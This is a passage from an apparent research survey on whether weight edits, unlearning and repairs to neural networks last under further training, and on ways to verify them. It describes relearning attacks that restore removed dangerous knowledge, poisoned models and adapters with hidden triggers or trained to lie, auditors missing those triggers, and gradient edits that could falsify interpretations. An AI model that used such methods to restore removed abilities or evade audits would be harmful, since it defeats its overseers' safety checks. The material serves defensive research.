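| Repaired | 0 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| Trained on the old decisions | −0.75 | −1.35 | 2.1 |
| The same, with the postcode weight frozen | 0 | −2.1 | 2.1 |

Further training on the old decisions brings the fault back in full, because the fault helps the network match those decisions. Freezing the edited weight doesn't prevent this, because the network can learn the same penalty from the phone prefix.

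A repair can also decay when the new training data are unrelated to it. If the new examples use the edited weights but don't involve the repaired behavior, training can overwrite those weights without raising the training loss. Even if the edited weights stay the same, training can change earlier layers so that the edited layer receives a different input and the edit no longer takes effect.

### Edited facts before and after fine-tuning

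Researchers have tested whether repairs survive further training mostly with knowledge edits. In *Quantifying Edits Decay in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) changed 100, 1,000 or 10,000 facts in several language models, fine-tuned the models and tested the facts again. The first version covers 232 combinations of model, facts, editing method and fine-tuning, with MEMIT and AlphaEdit as the editing methods. The KDD 2026 version adds a third editing method and covers 254 combinations.

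The fine-tuning data were 170,000 commonsense questions, nearly all multiple choice. DoRA is a variant of LoRA that adjusts the size and direction of the weights separately. The table shows how many of 1,000 edits from zsRE, a set of factual questions, worked at each stage.

| | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After DoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.1% | 84.5% | 85.3% | 98.7% |
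| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.3% | 84.7% | 81.7% | 99.0% |
| GPT2-XL, MEMIT | 77.9% | 43.5% | 45.2% | 81.2% |
| GPT2-XL, AlphaEdit | 93.1% | 54.5% | 55.1% | 24.7% |
| Llama2-7B, MEMIT | 51.4% | 46.5% | 46.0% | 10.2% |
| Llama2-7B, AlphaEdit | 93.2% | 50.5% | 51.5% | 24.4% |

Cheng and colleagues single out AlphaEdit on Llama2, where success fell from 93.23% to 50.45% after LoRA. Full fine-tuning lowered it even further. Averaged over the three models and all numbers of zsRE edits, full fine-tuning removed 38% of the original success rate, and LoRA and DoRA each removed just under 30%. The loss varied widely between models. With full fine-tuning, it was 4.5% on GPT-J but 74% on Llama2.

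In a few cases, fine-tuning did not reduce the success of edits. With MEMIT on GPT2-XL, success rose by 3.4 points after full fine-tuning, because some edits that had failed began to work. For example, the edited model gave Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue as "United States" before fine-tuning and as "English", the intended answer, afterwards. From reading examples by hand, Cheng and colleagues suspect that edits last longer when the new answer is a common word. Edits to "English" and "piano" survived, while an edit to "Lecanorales", an order of fungi, did not.

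Late successes like these can offset lost edits and hide them in the overall success rate. The study therefore also reports the edit flip ratio, the share of initially successful edits that fail after fine-tuning. Suppose 900 of 1,000 edits work at first. After fine-tuning, 90 of those 900 fail and 90 of the other 100 start to work. The success rate is still 90%, but the flip ratio is 90/900, or 10%.

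On zsRE, the flip ratio counts an edit as lost only if the model no longer ranks the new answer above the original, while the success rate requires the model to rank the new answer first. After LoRA fine-tuning on GPT-J with 1,000 MEMIT edits, the success rate fell by 14.6 points, but the flip ratio was 5.5%. For most of the lost edits, the model must therefore have switched to a third answer. For example, an edit changed the engraver Laurent Cars's workplace from Paris to Philadelphia, and the fine-tuned model output London.

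Not all the flip ratios are believable, so the success rates are safer to rely on. On CounterFact, another set of facts, the success rate and the flip ratio use the same criterion. With 10,000 MEMIT edits on GPT-J, success fell from 99.1% to 94.3% after LoRA, and the study gives a flip ratio of 22.4%. But only 0.9% of the edits had failed at first and could have started to work later, so at most about 5.7% can have flipped from working to failing.

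### Why AlphaEdit's edits faded faster

AlphaEdit's edits usually decayed more than MEMIT's under further training. With 100 zsRE edits on Llama2, fine-tuning with LoRA lowered MEMIT's score by 9.7 points and AlphaEdit's by 35.4. The proposed cause is that AlphaEdit restricts its edits to input directions that other knowledge hardly uses.

AlphaEdit protects other facts by restricting which part of the input an edit can use, and this could make the edit fragile. Suppose the key for a fact is (0.98, 0.2) and other knowledge uses only the first dimension. The edit can then use only the second, so it needs a weight of 5 there to change the output by 1. If fine-tuning alters an earlier layer and the key becomes (0.995, 0.1), the edit changes the output by only 0.5. An unrestricted edit that uses the whole key would still change it by about 0.99.

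AlphaEdit also had further to fall on Llama2, where it started far ahead of MEMIT in the table above and was still slightly ahead after LoRA. Both methods may have kept a similar core of edits that survive fine-tuning, with AlphaEdit losing mostly its additional ones. With 10,000 CounterFact edits on GPT-J, MEMIT lost more, as LoRA lowered its score by 4.8 points and left AlphaEdit's unchanged.

How many edits survive also depends on the content of the further training. Cheng and colleagues repeated six of their tests with HotpotQA, a set of questions that require factual knowledge, in place of the commonsense questions. Fewer edits survived in five of the six. In the test with the largest difference, 89.9% of edits still worked after training on the commonsense questions, compared with 75.6% after training on HotpotQA.

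Editing can also make later training less effective. In 122 of 144 cases, an edited model did worse on the commonsense tasks after fine-tuning than an unedited one. In the worst case, the edited model scored 36% instead of 80%.

These results come from factual edits to models released between 2019 and 2024. The researchers also tried a DeepSeek model but didn't fine-tune it because so few edits worked. The results don't show whether a repair to a general behavior, such as Qwen's loops, would last longer or fade sooner than a factual edit.

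### Training only some of the layers

If later training overwrites an edit, freezing the edited layers should help preserve it. Cheng and colleagues tested this on Llama2 after AlphaEdit had changed layers 4 to 8. They concluded that training only the edited layers or only the unedited ones removes more edits than training every layer, which would be surprising. The figures below, for CounterFact edits after DoRA fine-tuning, suggest a simpler explanation.

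| Layers trained | 100 edits | 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| All, as given in the layer comparison | 98.0% | 90.6% |
| All, as given in the main results | 61.0% | 56.9% |
| Edited layers only | 66.0% | 57.8% |
| Unedited layers only | 72.0% | 60.3% |

The first row is identical to the main results for GPT2-XL, so it probably belongs to the wrong model. Compared with the second row, training fewer layers removed slightly fewer edits. But even when the edited layers were not trained, the success rate for 1,000 edits fell to 60%. Training only the edited layers is also a poor way to remove unwanted edits, because the model learned the new tasks less well. Its score on HellaSwag, one of the commonsense tasks, was 32% instead of 89%.

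Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, had more success with freezing layers. They made single edits in an early layer of GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, and then trained only the layers above a chosen point. More edits survived when that point was higher. When they trained only the layers after the 40th, edited facts lasted as well as facts from pretraining. In another test, they edited layer 10 and trained a window of five layers at a time. Training damaged the edits most when the window was centered on layer 10 and less when it was farther away.

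The two studies may disagree because they let further training change different layers. Wen and Zhang's first test froze the edited layer and everything before it, so the edited layer's input and output stayed exactly the same. Cheng and colleagues let the layers before the edit change, which can shift the keys that the edit responds to. They also made 100 or 1,000 edits at once, and edits made together may interact.

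### Edited facts and pretrained facts

Wen and Zhang mainly tested whether edited facts are more fragile than facts learned in pretraining. They chose 150 facts that GPT-2 XL had clearly learned, 50 to edit and 100 to leave alone. They edited with ROME, MEMIT, ordinary fine-tuning of one layer, and MALMEN, which trains a second network to calculate weight changes. They then trained the model further on web text, factual statements in the same format as the edits, film reviews to classify, or instructions with answers. They removed any training text that shared keywords with the tested facts, so that the new data couldn't contradict an edit.

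Editing itself reduced the model's accuracy on pretrained facts from 100% to about 80%, where it stayed through all four kinds of further training. Accuracy on edited facts started at 100% and generally ended lower than accuracy on pretrained facts. ROME's edits did badly with three kinds of training but held up best when the model was trained on factual statements in the same format as the edits. MALMEN's edits lasted about as well as pretrained facts, except when the model was trained on those statements. An edit that survives one kind of fine-tuning may therefore not survive another.

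A model's confidence in an edited answer does not reliably predict whether the edit will last. On average, the model gave more than 99% probability to edited answers and about 60% to pretrained ones, yet the pretrained ones lasted better. In one example, ROME changed the model's answer for the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5 from Microsoft to Apple. The probability of "Apple" started at 99.2%, then fell to 29.7% after less than half a pass through the web text and to 4.9% after 1.2 passes. "Intel" was then the most likely answer, and "Microsoft" never returned to the top three.

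Wen and Zhang suggest that a model learns a fact in pretraining from many different sentences and stores it across many layers, while an edit writes it to one or a few layers, often using a single wording. This fits the redundancy that makes old knowledge hard to delete.

### Removed abilities that return

The usual way to test whether a removed ability stays removed is a relearning attack, which means deliberately fine-tuning the model on the material it was supposed to forget. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) ran this attack on 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B that had undergone unlearning of dangerous knowledge about biology and computer security. The version treated with RMU regained 27 percentage points of accuracy, and one treated with an RMU variant regained 30. Some others regained little, but only because unlearning had already ruined their general abilities.

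Comparisons with knowledge editing have the same problem. Gur-Arieh and colleagues erased concepts from Gemma-2-2B and then retrained it on related text. Accuracy on the erased concepts recovered to 79% with RMU and 85% with ELM, both fine-tuning methods, but only to 52% with MEMIT, a knowledge-editing method. MEMIT had also cut performance on similar topics to 38% of its original level and general knowledge to 57%, so the lower recovery probably reflects damage to the model more than durable removal.

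Further training can weaken unlearning even with newer methods. *BLADE* (2026) reports nearly perfect unlearning of facts about invented authors, with a combined score of 0.97 out of 1 for forgetting and for keeping other abilities, but one pass of fine-tuning on the forgotten facts weakened the result. According to the survey *SoK* (2025), even a small amount of fine-tuning on related but harmless data can bring back supposedly forgotten information.

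*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) argues that relearning easily reverses unlearning because existing methods mainly change the model along the directions in which its activations vary most. Changes along directions with little variation are harder to reverse, and a method that concentrates on them kept more of the removed knowledge from returning.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that even perfect behavior after a repair doesn't guarantee that the repair will last. They trained one small language model on English and Korean, and another of the same design on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's output probabilities on text in both languages, until their outputs were almost indistinguishable. When they trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it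 much faster. Its outputs had stopped showing its Korean, but it had kept what it needed to recover the language. Ordinary tests of reliability and locality would have missed this difference because they measure only outputs.

### Distilling a repaired model into a fresh one

In the same experiment, Lee and colleagues used distillation, which trains one model (the student) to imitate another (the teacher). A student that started from random weights and imitated the English-only model learned Korean about as slowly as that model did. The researchers then used models that had gone through ordinary unlearning as teachers. The new students, which also started from random weights, resisted relearning much better than their teachers.

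Distillation resembles full replacement, but it trains the student on the teacher's outputs instead of building it from rules or code. The student learns only what appears in those outputs, so it doesn't receive most of the unread remainder r, where a suppressed ability can survive. Difference write-back keeps r, so it better preserves abilities that nobody read, but it is presumably worse at permanently removing an ability.

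Training a fresh student is expensive. To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues developed UNDO, which damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation. Each weight θ becomes

θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αβN

where N is random noise, β sets its strength and α determines how much of the old model to destroy. With α = 0, nothing changes, and with α = β = 1, the student starts from scratch. The damaged model then learns to imitate the unlearned one until it regains at least 95% of its performance on the abilities to be kept, or until it has gone through the pretraining data once. A larger α gives more resistance to relearning but needs more training. For Korean, α = 0.2 already helped noticeably, while removing multiplication and division from an arithmetic model required at least 0.55.

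At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, with 60–80% of the computation. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. UNDO did less well on a real model, Gemma-2-2B, where it slowed the return of dangerous knowledge but lowered general knowledge scores by an average of 4.88%. Other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they trained too little, since they distilled on only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining used.

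If the repaired teacher still shows part of the fault, distillation can pass it on to the student. A student trained from scratch also may not store anything where the edit was made, so a reviewer who approved a particular weight change would have to inspect the new model too. Distillation removes the edited model's head start in relearning the old behavior, but even the best student can relearn it if later training data reinforce it.

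### Tests on repairs made through a readable form

There seem to be no published tests of whether repairs made through sparse circuits or weight components survive later training. The evidence for repairs made through rules and concepts is indirect. Training changed many of the rules inserted by KBANN, as intended, and quickly ruined the networks in Lehmann's experiment. Retraining also replaced the deleted background concepts in Enouen and Galhotra's concept bottlenecks with new ones, which is the phone-prefix problem in a real model.

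The evidence for edits to sparse features is more direct, though it covers only concept erasure. Gur-Arieh and colleagues report that PISCES was 28–38% more robust to relearning than the methods they compared it with. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* later tested PISCES, CRISP and RMU and found that a little training on paragraphs about the erased concept undid much of the erasure. On Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on the erased concepts returned to 70–76% with earlier methods, compared with 25% for guessing.

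Its explanation is that these methods edit only the MLP layers, while part of the knowledge is in the token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before the first layer. The method it proposes, EMBER, splits the embeddings into directions that small groups of tokens share, such as "Harry", "Hogwarts" and "wand". A language model checks which directions belong to the concept, and EMBER subtracts them from the embedding e of each affected token:

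e′ = e − δ Σ yᵢzᵢ

Here zᵢ is a direction to remove, yᵢ is how much of it the token contains, and δ is the strength of the edit. The edit leaves the part of e that the decomposition did not capture unchanged, as in difference write-back.

Adding EMBER to CRISP or RMU reduced accuracy after relearning by 31–33% on Llama and 16–24% on Gemma-2-2B. With EMBER and a similar edit to the MLP layers, accuracy on Llama rose only from 29% before relearning to 35% after. These results are the best evidence that a repair through readable parts can last, and they suggest that durability depends on reaching every place where the model stores the unwanted knowledge. But they cover only one kind of repair and a small amount of later training. EMBER also changes the names and terms through which the model would relearn the concept, so the results may not apply to faults that aren't tied to particular words.

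### Ways to keep a repair

If one organization controls the whole process, it can fine-tune first and repair afterwards. This doesn't work when others will fine-tune the model later.

Freezing the edited layer and everything before it protects the edit's direct effect, but later layers can still learn to respond to it differently. Wen and Zhang point out that freezing also limits what the model can learn. In their tests, models with more frozen layers needed more passes through the data to reach the same result. If a model has many repairs in different layers, freezing may leave little of it to train.

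A penalty allows all the weights to change but discourages changes that would undo the repair. In the loan model, penalizing changes to the postcode weight would fail for the same reason as freezing it. The penalty has to protect the effect. If c is the total contribution of living in the area, which was −0.6 after the repair and −2.1 in the old decisions, training could minimize

(c + 2.1)² + λ(c + 0.6)²

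With λ = 9, the minimum is at c = −0.75, so most of the repair survives. This requires someone to specify which behavior to protect and supply examples of it. Cheng and colleagues propose penalizing activation changes in the edited layers and restricting fine-tuning to directions the edit doesn't use, but they didn't test either idea.

Developers can test the repair after each training run and reapply it if necessary, which puts no restrictions on training. If fine-tuning has changed the network only moderately, adding the original weight difference again may be enough. The *WeightCode* experiments partly support this, since edits copied between classifiers fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights kept most of their effect. Reapplying many knowledge edits after every update is riskier, because MEMIT and ROME quickly damaged models when researchers applied edits one after another.

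Rerunning the program that calculated the edit is more flexible, because it adapts the edit to the changed network. *WeightCode* reports that a rerun takes a few minutes and needs no language model, while writing a program takes 30 to 130 minutes. The reruns worked on independently trained networks, which should be harder to repair than a fine-tuned copy of the same network. But nobody has fine-tuned a repaired network on a different task and then rerun the program. The only test of later gradient training used the same task, which rewarded the repair. The net gain rose slightly, from 31.75 to 33.35 points for noise and from 17.98 to 18.00 for reduced contrast.

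The evidence is better for one edit program following another. After a program had made an image classifier resistant to noise, Claude wrote six alternative programs to improve the edited network's accuracy under low contrast. They raised it by 5.2 to 14.5 points and changed accuracy under noise by at most 0.23 points. In the opposite order, six noise programs raised accuracy under noise by 30.9 to 37.7 points and changed accuracy under low contrast by at most 0.28 points. While writing each new program, Claude could see the earlier one's code, and its checks reported any loss of the earlier repair. None of the six contrast programs changed the two units that contained the main noise gate.

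A repair program can damage repairs made after it was written. A contrast program written for the original network overwrote MLP units that did almost nothing on clean images. When it was rerun after the noise repair, those units included the two in the noise gate, which stay inactive until noise appears. The rerun broke the classification of 1,224 of 4,000 noisy test images, and overwriting the two gate units accounted for 81% of the loss. A stored program therefore needs a list of existing repairs to avoid, or at least a test for each of them before anyone accepts its output.

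Early repairs can also use up the allowance for side effects. In an exploratory test, Claude repaired another classifier for four kinds of image corruption in turn, with an allowance of 60 lost images out of 4,000 clean ones for the whole series. All four repairs survived to the end, but the first two used the entire allowance, and the third and fourth added only 0.78 and 0.53 points on the corruptions they targeted.

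## Checking that a repair did what was intended

A repair can go wrong during extraction, editing or write-back, and a single test score for the finished network isn't enough to tell which step failed. Agents in Faro and colleagues' benchmark often undid correct edits because the score hadn't changed. Checking each step separately is more informative.

### Comparing the network with its readable form

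To check extraction, an engineer writes the unedited form back to the weights and compares the result with the original network. To check the edit, they compare the repaired network with the original on inputs where the output should stay the same. To check write-back, they compare the repaired network with the edited form that somebody approved.

The loan model from the first section shows what these comparisons can find. The table gives the total points that two applicants receive for job, postcode and phone prefix. Both applicants have spent five years in their current job.

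| Applicant | Original | Unedited form written back | Edited form | Full replacement | Difference write-back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the area | −0.1 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.4 |
| From elsewhere | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |

Writing back the unedited form lowers the scores by 1.4 and 2.0 points, because extraction dropped two of the weights. Full replacement matches the edited form exactly, but it lowers the score of the applicant from elsewhere by 2.0 points, and the edit shouldn't have affected that applicant. Difference write-back doesn't change that applicant's score, but its results differ from the edited form's by 1.4 and 2.0 points. The gaps were the same before the edit, so write-back worked. In a deep network, the gaps can shift even after a correct write-back, because the old and new parts interact in later layers.

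Such comparisons normally use a sample of inputs. If n randomly drawn inputs show no mismatch, the true mismatch rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The Python programs decompiled from Astra's Breakout network matched it in all 49,189 states tested, which would put the rate below about 0.006% if the states were drawn independently. The bound is looser if the states resemble one another, and it doesn't apply to kinds of states that the sample left out. Goworek and colleagues found that the programs match Astra's network even on impossible boards, because its decision units always switch fully on or off. The network that Claude Opus 5.5 wrote has much smaller weights in its decision units, and exact rules for it exist only for boards that can occur in a game.

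Ordinary samples almost never contain a planted trigger, so ruling one out requires a proof that covers every input in some class.

### The smallest change that meets a requirement

Many networks use ReLU units, which switch off when their input is negative. As long as no unit switches on or off, the network is a linear function of its input, so its graph consists of flat pieces that meet where a unit switches. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) uses this structure to compute the smallest change to one layer's weights that satisfies a list of requirements.

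Their example network has a single input x. For positive x, its output is

y = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1)

This gives −0.5 at x = 0.5 and −1 at x = 1.5. Suppose the output must lie between −1 and −0.8 at the first point and between −0.2 and 0 at the second. Let a and b be the changes to the weights on x in the first and second unit. If the same units stay on, the new outputs are

at x = 0.5: −0.5 − 0.5a

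at x = 1.5: −1 − 1.5a + 1.5b

Both are linear in a and b, so a linear program can find the smallest solution, a = 0.6 and b = 1.13. The outputs become −0.8 and −0.2, just inside the limits.

This solution would fail in an ordinary network, because raising the second unit's weight from 1 to 2.13 also makes the unit switch on at x = 0.47 instead of x = 1. The unit would then be active at x = 0.5 and push the output there to −0.73, outside the limits. Because each weight affects both the values and the switching points, the general problem is NP-hard, which means nobody knows an efficient method for it. Sotoudeh and Thakur avoid this problem by keeping two copies of the network, one with the old weights to determine which units are on and one with the new weights to compute the values.

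The repaired network is about twice as large as the original, and its output can jump. In the example, it jumps from −1.6 to −0.47 at x = 1, where the original network's output was continuous. Tao, Nawas and colleagues (2023), in *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, later guaranteed repairs without changing the network's architecture.

The method can also cover infinitely many inputs. Suppose the original network's output must stay between −0.8 and −0.4 for every x from 0.5 to 1.5. The output follows a straight line on each side of x = 1, and a straight line stays within limits if both its ends do, so checking x = 0.5, x = 1 (from both sides) and x = 1.5 is enough. Lowering the first unit's weight by 0.2 meets the requirement across the whole range.

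Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 727,626 weights, using 752 photos of a kind that such networks often misclassify. Before the repair, the network classified 18.6% of them correctly. The best repair classified all 752 correctly and lowered accuracy on ordinary photos by 5.3 percentage points, compared with at least 13.4 for fine-tuning. For two of the ten layers, the method also proved that no repair of that layer alone could work, which failed fine-tuning runs cannot prove.

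They also repaired a digit classifier with 88,010 weights so that it was guaranteed to classify 100 images correctly at every degree of fog between their clear and foggy versions. The best repair raised accuracy on other foggy digits from 19.5% to 65.5%. Fine-tuning with a good learning rate reached 79.5% and did less damage to accuracy on clear digits than that repair, but with a poor learning rate it lowered accuracy on clear digits by 31 points. A repair guaranteed to work on chosen inputs therefore won't necessarily do better than fine-tuning on others.

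The third network, with 13,350 weights, advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. The safety property covers a five-dimensional region of inputs, but at this size Sotoudeh and Thakur could map the flat pieces only in two dimensions, so they repaired ten two-dimensional slices. The repaired network satisfied the property everywhere on those slices and at all but 290 of 5,466 other points where the original had violated it. The repair made none of 5,466 previously correct points wrong, while fine-tuning made 650 of them wrong.

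### Finding the faulty unit first

Programmers usually locate a bug before they fix it, and Usman, Gopinath and colleagues (2021), in *NNrepair*, do the same with networks. They look for patterns of active and inactive units that correctly classified inputs of one class share. In their small example, a certain unit is off for every correct input of class 0 but on for a misclassified one, where its value is

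2 × 2.5 − 1.5 × 2.75 = 0.875

The numbers 2.5 and 2.75 are outputs of the previous layer. A constraint solver changes the weight from −1.5 to −1.9, which lowers the unit's value to −0.225 and switches it off. The constraints also keep the pattern the same on correctly classified examples.

NNrepair calculates a separate repair for each class and then combines them. Each repair is guaranteed only for the examples given to the solver, and combining the repairs can break even that guarantee. A repair to an inner layer guarantees the pattern of active units but not the network's final answer.

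The repair worked best on a digit classifier that an attacker had trained to answer "7" whenever a white square appeared in the corner. Accuracy on images with the square rose from 10.4% to 55.9%, while accuracy on clean images fell by 3.1 points. On a classifier of small color photos with 890,000 weights, the best repair of the same kind of fault raised accuracy on images with the square by only 3.8 points. In both cases the solver received images containing the square, so the method repaired a fault whose trigger the researchers already knew.

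### Requirements on how the output changes

Some requirements concern a network's gradient, which measures how its output responds to a small change in the input. A bank might require that, for a given applicant, a small change in income can never lower the score. Tao and Thakur, in *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks*, introduced ProGrad in 2025 to enforce such requirements. It looks for new weights θ′ that

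minimize ‖θ′ − θ‖, subject to ∂N/∂x ∈ Q at each listed input

where N is the network's output and Q is the set of permitted gradients.

The gradient contains products of weights from different layers, so it isn't linear if several weight matrices change at once. In the basic version of ProGrad, only one weight matrix and the biases can change, and every ReLU unit must keep its on or off state for the listed inputs. The gradient is then linear in the changed weights, and a linear program can find a solution without a second copy of the network. These conditions may exclude some valid repairs, so one could still exist even if the linear program finds no solution.

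Tao and Thakur applied this to attribution scores, gradient-based estimates of how much each word or image region contributed to an answer. For 200 sentences whose sentiment Qwen3-1.7B had misjudged, they required its scores to be close to those of a larger model. ProGrad met every constraint, while fine-tuning met 38%. Accuracy on other sentences rose from 85.9% to 88.1%. On ResNet152, an image classifier, ProGrad met all constraints for 1,000 images in just under four hours, and accuracy fell from 78.3% to 77.4%.

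The guarantee covers only the listed inputs. Attribution scores are also used to explain a network's decisions, and Tao and Thakur warn that someone could use ProGrad to tamper with how a network is interpreted. After such an edit, good scores on the edited sentences are no evidence that the network now decides for good reasons, because the edit forced those scores to be good.

### Computing the probability that a policy fails

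Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, had two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, write the weights of small policy networks. A program called Storm then checked each network against a formal description of its environment. Storm explores every state that the policy can reach and calculates the probability p(s) of meeting the requirement from each state s:

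p(s) = Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) p(s′)

Here π(s) is the policy's action in s, and P gives the chance that this action leads to state s′. The value is 1 once the policy has met the requirement and 0 once it has violated it. For example, if an action takes a robot to its goal 80% of the time, leaves it where it is 10% of the time and drops it into a hole the other 10%, then its chance p of reaching the goal satisfies p = 0.8 + 0.1p, so p is about 0.89.

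In one task, a taxi with a small fuel tank had to complete two jobs without ever carrying a passenger with less than 4 units of fuel. In the notation that Storm uses, this is

P≥1 (¬(passenger ∧ fuel < 4) U jobs_done = 2)

where U means "until". One network that DeepSeek wrote met the requirement with probability 1, although it chose the best action in only 37.9% of states. Its mistakes were in states that didn't affect the result. DeepSeek then repaired the network using a list of best actions. Accuracy rose to 98.4%, but the probability of meeting the requirement fell to 0, presumably because one of the few remaining mistakes was on the taxi's route. After feedback from Storm, DeepSeek restored the probability to 1 in a single round. An accuracy test would have approved the broken repair and rejected the safe original.

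Gross also checked whether the written weights produced the actions the language model had specified. Each answer listed 5 to 20 states with the intended action for each, and a program ran the network on those states. Of DeepSeek's 67 answers, 14 failed this check. Another 32 had weights of the wrong shape, usually because the model had miscounted the rows of a matrix.

Each of these methods covers a different combination of network, requirement and inputs:

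| Method | Largest network | Requirement | Where the guarantee holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provable repair, single images | 727,626 weights | Correct class | 752 photos |
| Provable repair, regions | 88,010 weights | Correct class | 100 lines between images |
| NNrepair | 890,000 weights | Correct class or pattern of active units | Examples given to the solver, before repairs are combined |
| ProGrad | 1.7 billion weights | Limits on gradients | 200 sentences |
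| Model checking | About 1,600 weights | Probability of a sequence of events | Every state the policy can reach, in a model with up to 16,496 states |

The guarantee for the largest network covers 200 sentences. The only guarantee that covers everything a network might encounter is for a network with 64 hidden units, and it depends on the formal description of the environment being correct.

### Properties that nobody can write down

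Before a computer can prove a property, someone must write it as a formula. This can be done for fuel, which is a number in the taxi's environment, and for "the classifier answers fox squirrel", which means that one output is larger than the others. But nobody can write a formula for which arrangements of pixels show a fox squirrel, so Sotoudeh and Thakur had to supply a list of photos.

"Does not deceive" has no formula either. Whether an answer is deceptive depends on what the model represents as true and what the listener will conclude from the answer, and neither is available to a solver as a variable. A developer could train a classifier to detect deception and prove that a repaired model always gets a low score on certain inputs. But the proof would cover only the classifier's score, so the model could still give deceptive answers that the classifier misses.

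A precise formula can also leave something out. Gross took the six networks that the language models had written for two taxi jobs and checked them on three jobs. All six completed two jobs with certainty, but two never completed the third. The original property could not reveal this fault because it stops applying once the second job is done. Two of the six networks also failed the fuel requirement, which the instructions had not included.

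### Inspecting weights without a formula

An auditor who can't state a property might still notice something suspicious in the weights. Goworek and colleagues tested this by training networks on three games not in the original experiments and showing Astra the weights as plain numbers. Astra could not run code or the network.

One game was Whac-A-Mole, in which the player walks to a hole and hits a mole by choosing "no-op", the action that normally does nothing. Astra found the nine holes and named the game in all three attempts, but it inferred that the player collected moles by stepping on them. In another game, the player is an asteroid that falls towards a spaceship while dodging its shots. Astra identified where the asteroid had to go, but it missed the shots and called the game Frogger every time. It did better in one of three attempts at a third game, where "up" and "down" fire shots.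 It inferred that these actions must do something other than move the player, who never leaves the middle row.

The layout is easier to find because training leaves it in the first layer's weights. If no object ever appears in a cell of the board, the weights from that cell receive no updates and stay small. A person can see the same pattern in a simple heatmap of the weights. The effect of each action is harder to see and matters more for an audit.

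Goworek and colleagues then gave Astra pairs of language models or adapters and asked which one was poisoned or malicious. The poisoned models had 190 million parameters and produced gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared.

| What Astra had to pick out | Correct |
|---|---|
| Model poisoned throughout training | 10 of 10 |
| Model poisoned by extra training afterwards | 7 of 10 |
| Adapter that makes a model lie or run a scam | 23 of 32 |
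| Adapter with a hidden trigger | 13 of 32 and 17 of 32, at two reasoning settings |

Guessing would produce at least 7 correct answers out of 10 about 17% of the time, so the second result is weak evidence. The third is stronger evidence, since guessing would do as well only about 1% of the time. But Astra never found a trigger or described what a malicious model or adapter did. When an adapter was trained to lie, Astra could often detect a problem but could not identify it as lying.

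The perfect score also depended on some rare tokens whose vectors had been trained in the poisoned model but looked untouched in the clean one. Astra identified these tokens as the trigger, but their vectors were probably trained by the gibberish, which used the whole vocabulary. Astra was also told that one of the two models was poisoned and had a clean one for comparison. A real auditor may lack these advantages. Astra might do better with programming tools, which this test did not allow.

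A repair that passes its own test still needs inspection, because it can also carry a second behavior, as Mendoza-Smith (2026) shows in *A Useful Weight Repair Can Carry a Second Behaviour*.

### Whether readable code is a basis for safety

Some researchers want to avoid inspecting weights by replacing the network with code. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that people can control very powerful AI only if they build it to provably satisfy human-specified requirements. They expect AI to help by working out what networks have learned and by writing the proofs. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) set the standard that harm should be impossible "according to the laws of physics".

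The argument relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. A powerful AI can search for the code and the proof without anyone having to trust it, because a simple program can check the result. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) says such a checker takes 300 lines of Python. At the time of the talk, AI systems could write verified code for 82% of tasks in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. These figures are a year old and have probably risen. Tegmark also conjectures that a larger share of a network's knowledge can be extracted as networks become more intelligent.

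In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, John Wentworth disputes the assumption that symbolic systems are easier to understand. His example is a small diagram in which rain and a sprinkler both make a sidewalk wet. The diagram looks clear because its parts have familiar names. If random strings replaced those names, its content would be the same, but a reader would no longer know what it was about. Nothing in the diagram guarantees that the part labeled "rain" corresponds to rain.

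Gross's experiment is a small version of the arrangement that Tegmark and Omohundro propose. The language models were unreliable, but Storm detected the failure that the accuracy figure didn't show. Storm checked the network directly, though, and didn't need readable code. The success rates for verified code don't measure extraction, because writing code to a given specification is a different task from recovering what a trained network knows. The Breakout networks that were completely decompiled were ones that language models had designed as programs. For handwritten digits, there may be no short program to extract.

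Wentworth's point about names applies to Gross's proof. The variable "passenger" means a passenger because whoever described the environment defined it that way. In a real taxi, another network would have to detect passengers from camera images, and the proof would hold only if that network detected them correctly. KBANN and concept bottlenecks had the same weakness, because a unit's name didn't always match what it computed.

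But Wentworth underestimates what people can do without names. Goworek and colleagues also gave Opus 5.5 and Astra the Breakout network without telling them anything about the game. Both wrote Python that reproduced the network's outputs in every board situation and worked out that the inputs formed a 10 × 10 grid. Someone could trace, test and edit such a program before knowing what it was for. But the Breakout network uses few of its weights, and a symbolic model with billions of unnamed parts would probably be as hard to understand as a neural network of that size.

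Developers could try to keep networks simple enough to read from the start. According to a comment on *Insofar as you've missed reality's ontology*, gentle pressure towards a readable form barely changes the network, while strong pressure severely impairs it. The comment leaves open that some amount in between might work.

Tegmark and Omohundro accept that some requirements are hard to formalize. In a passage quoted by Stephen Downes, they recommend starting with "very well-specified challenges" such as cybersecurity before trying to specify "don't drive humanity extinct". Their approach looks most promising for such software, where engineers can define each variable and write down what must never happen. It doesn't yet offer a way to prove that a repair has stopped a language model from deceiving people, because that proof would need a formal definition of deception, which translating the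 model into code wouldn't provide.
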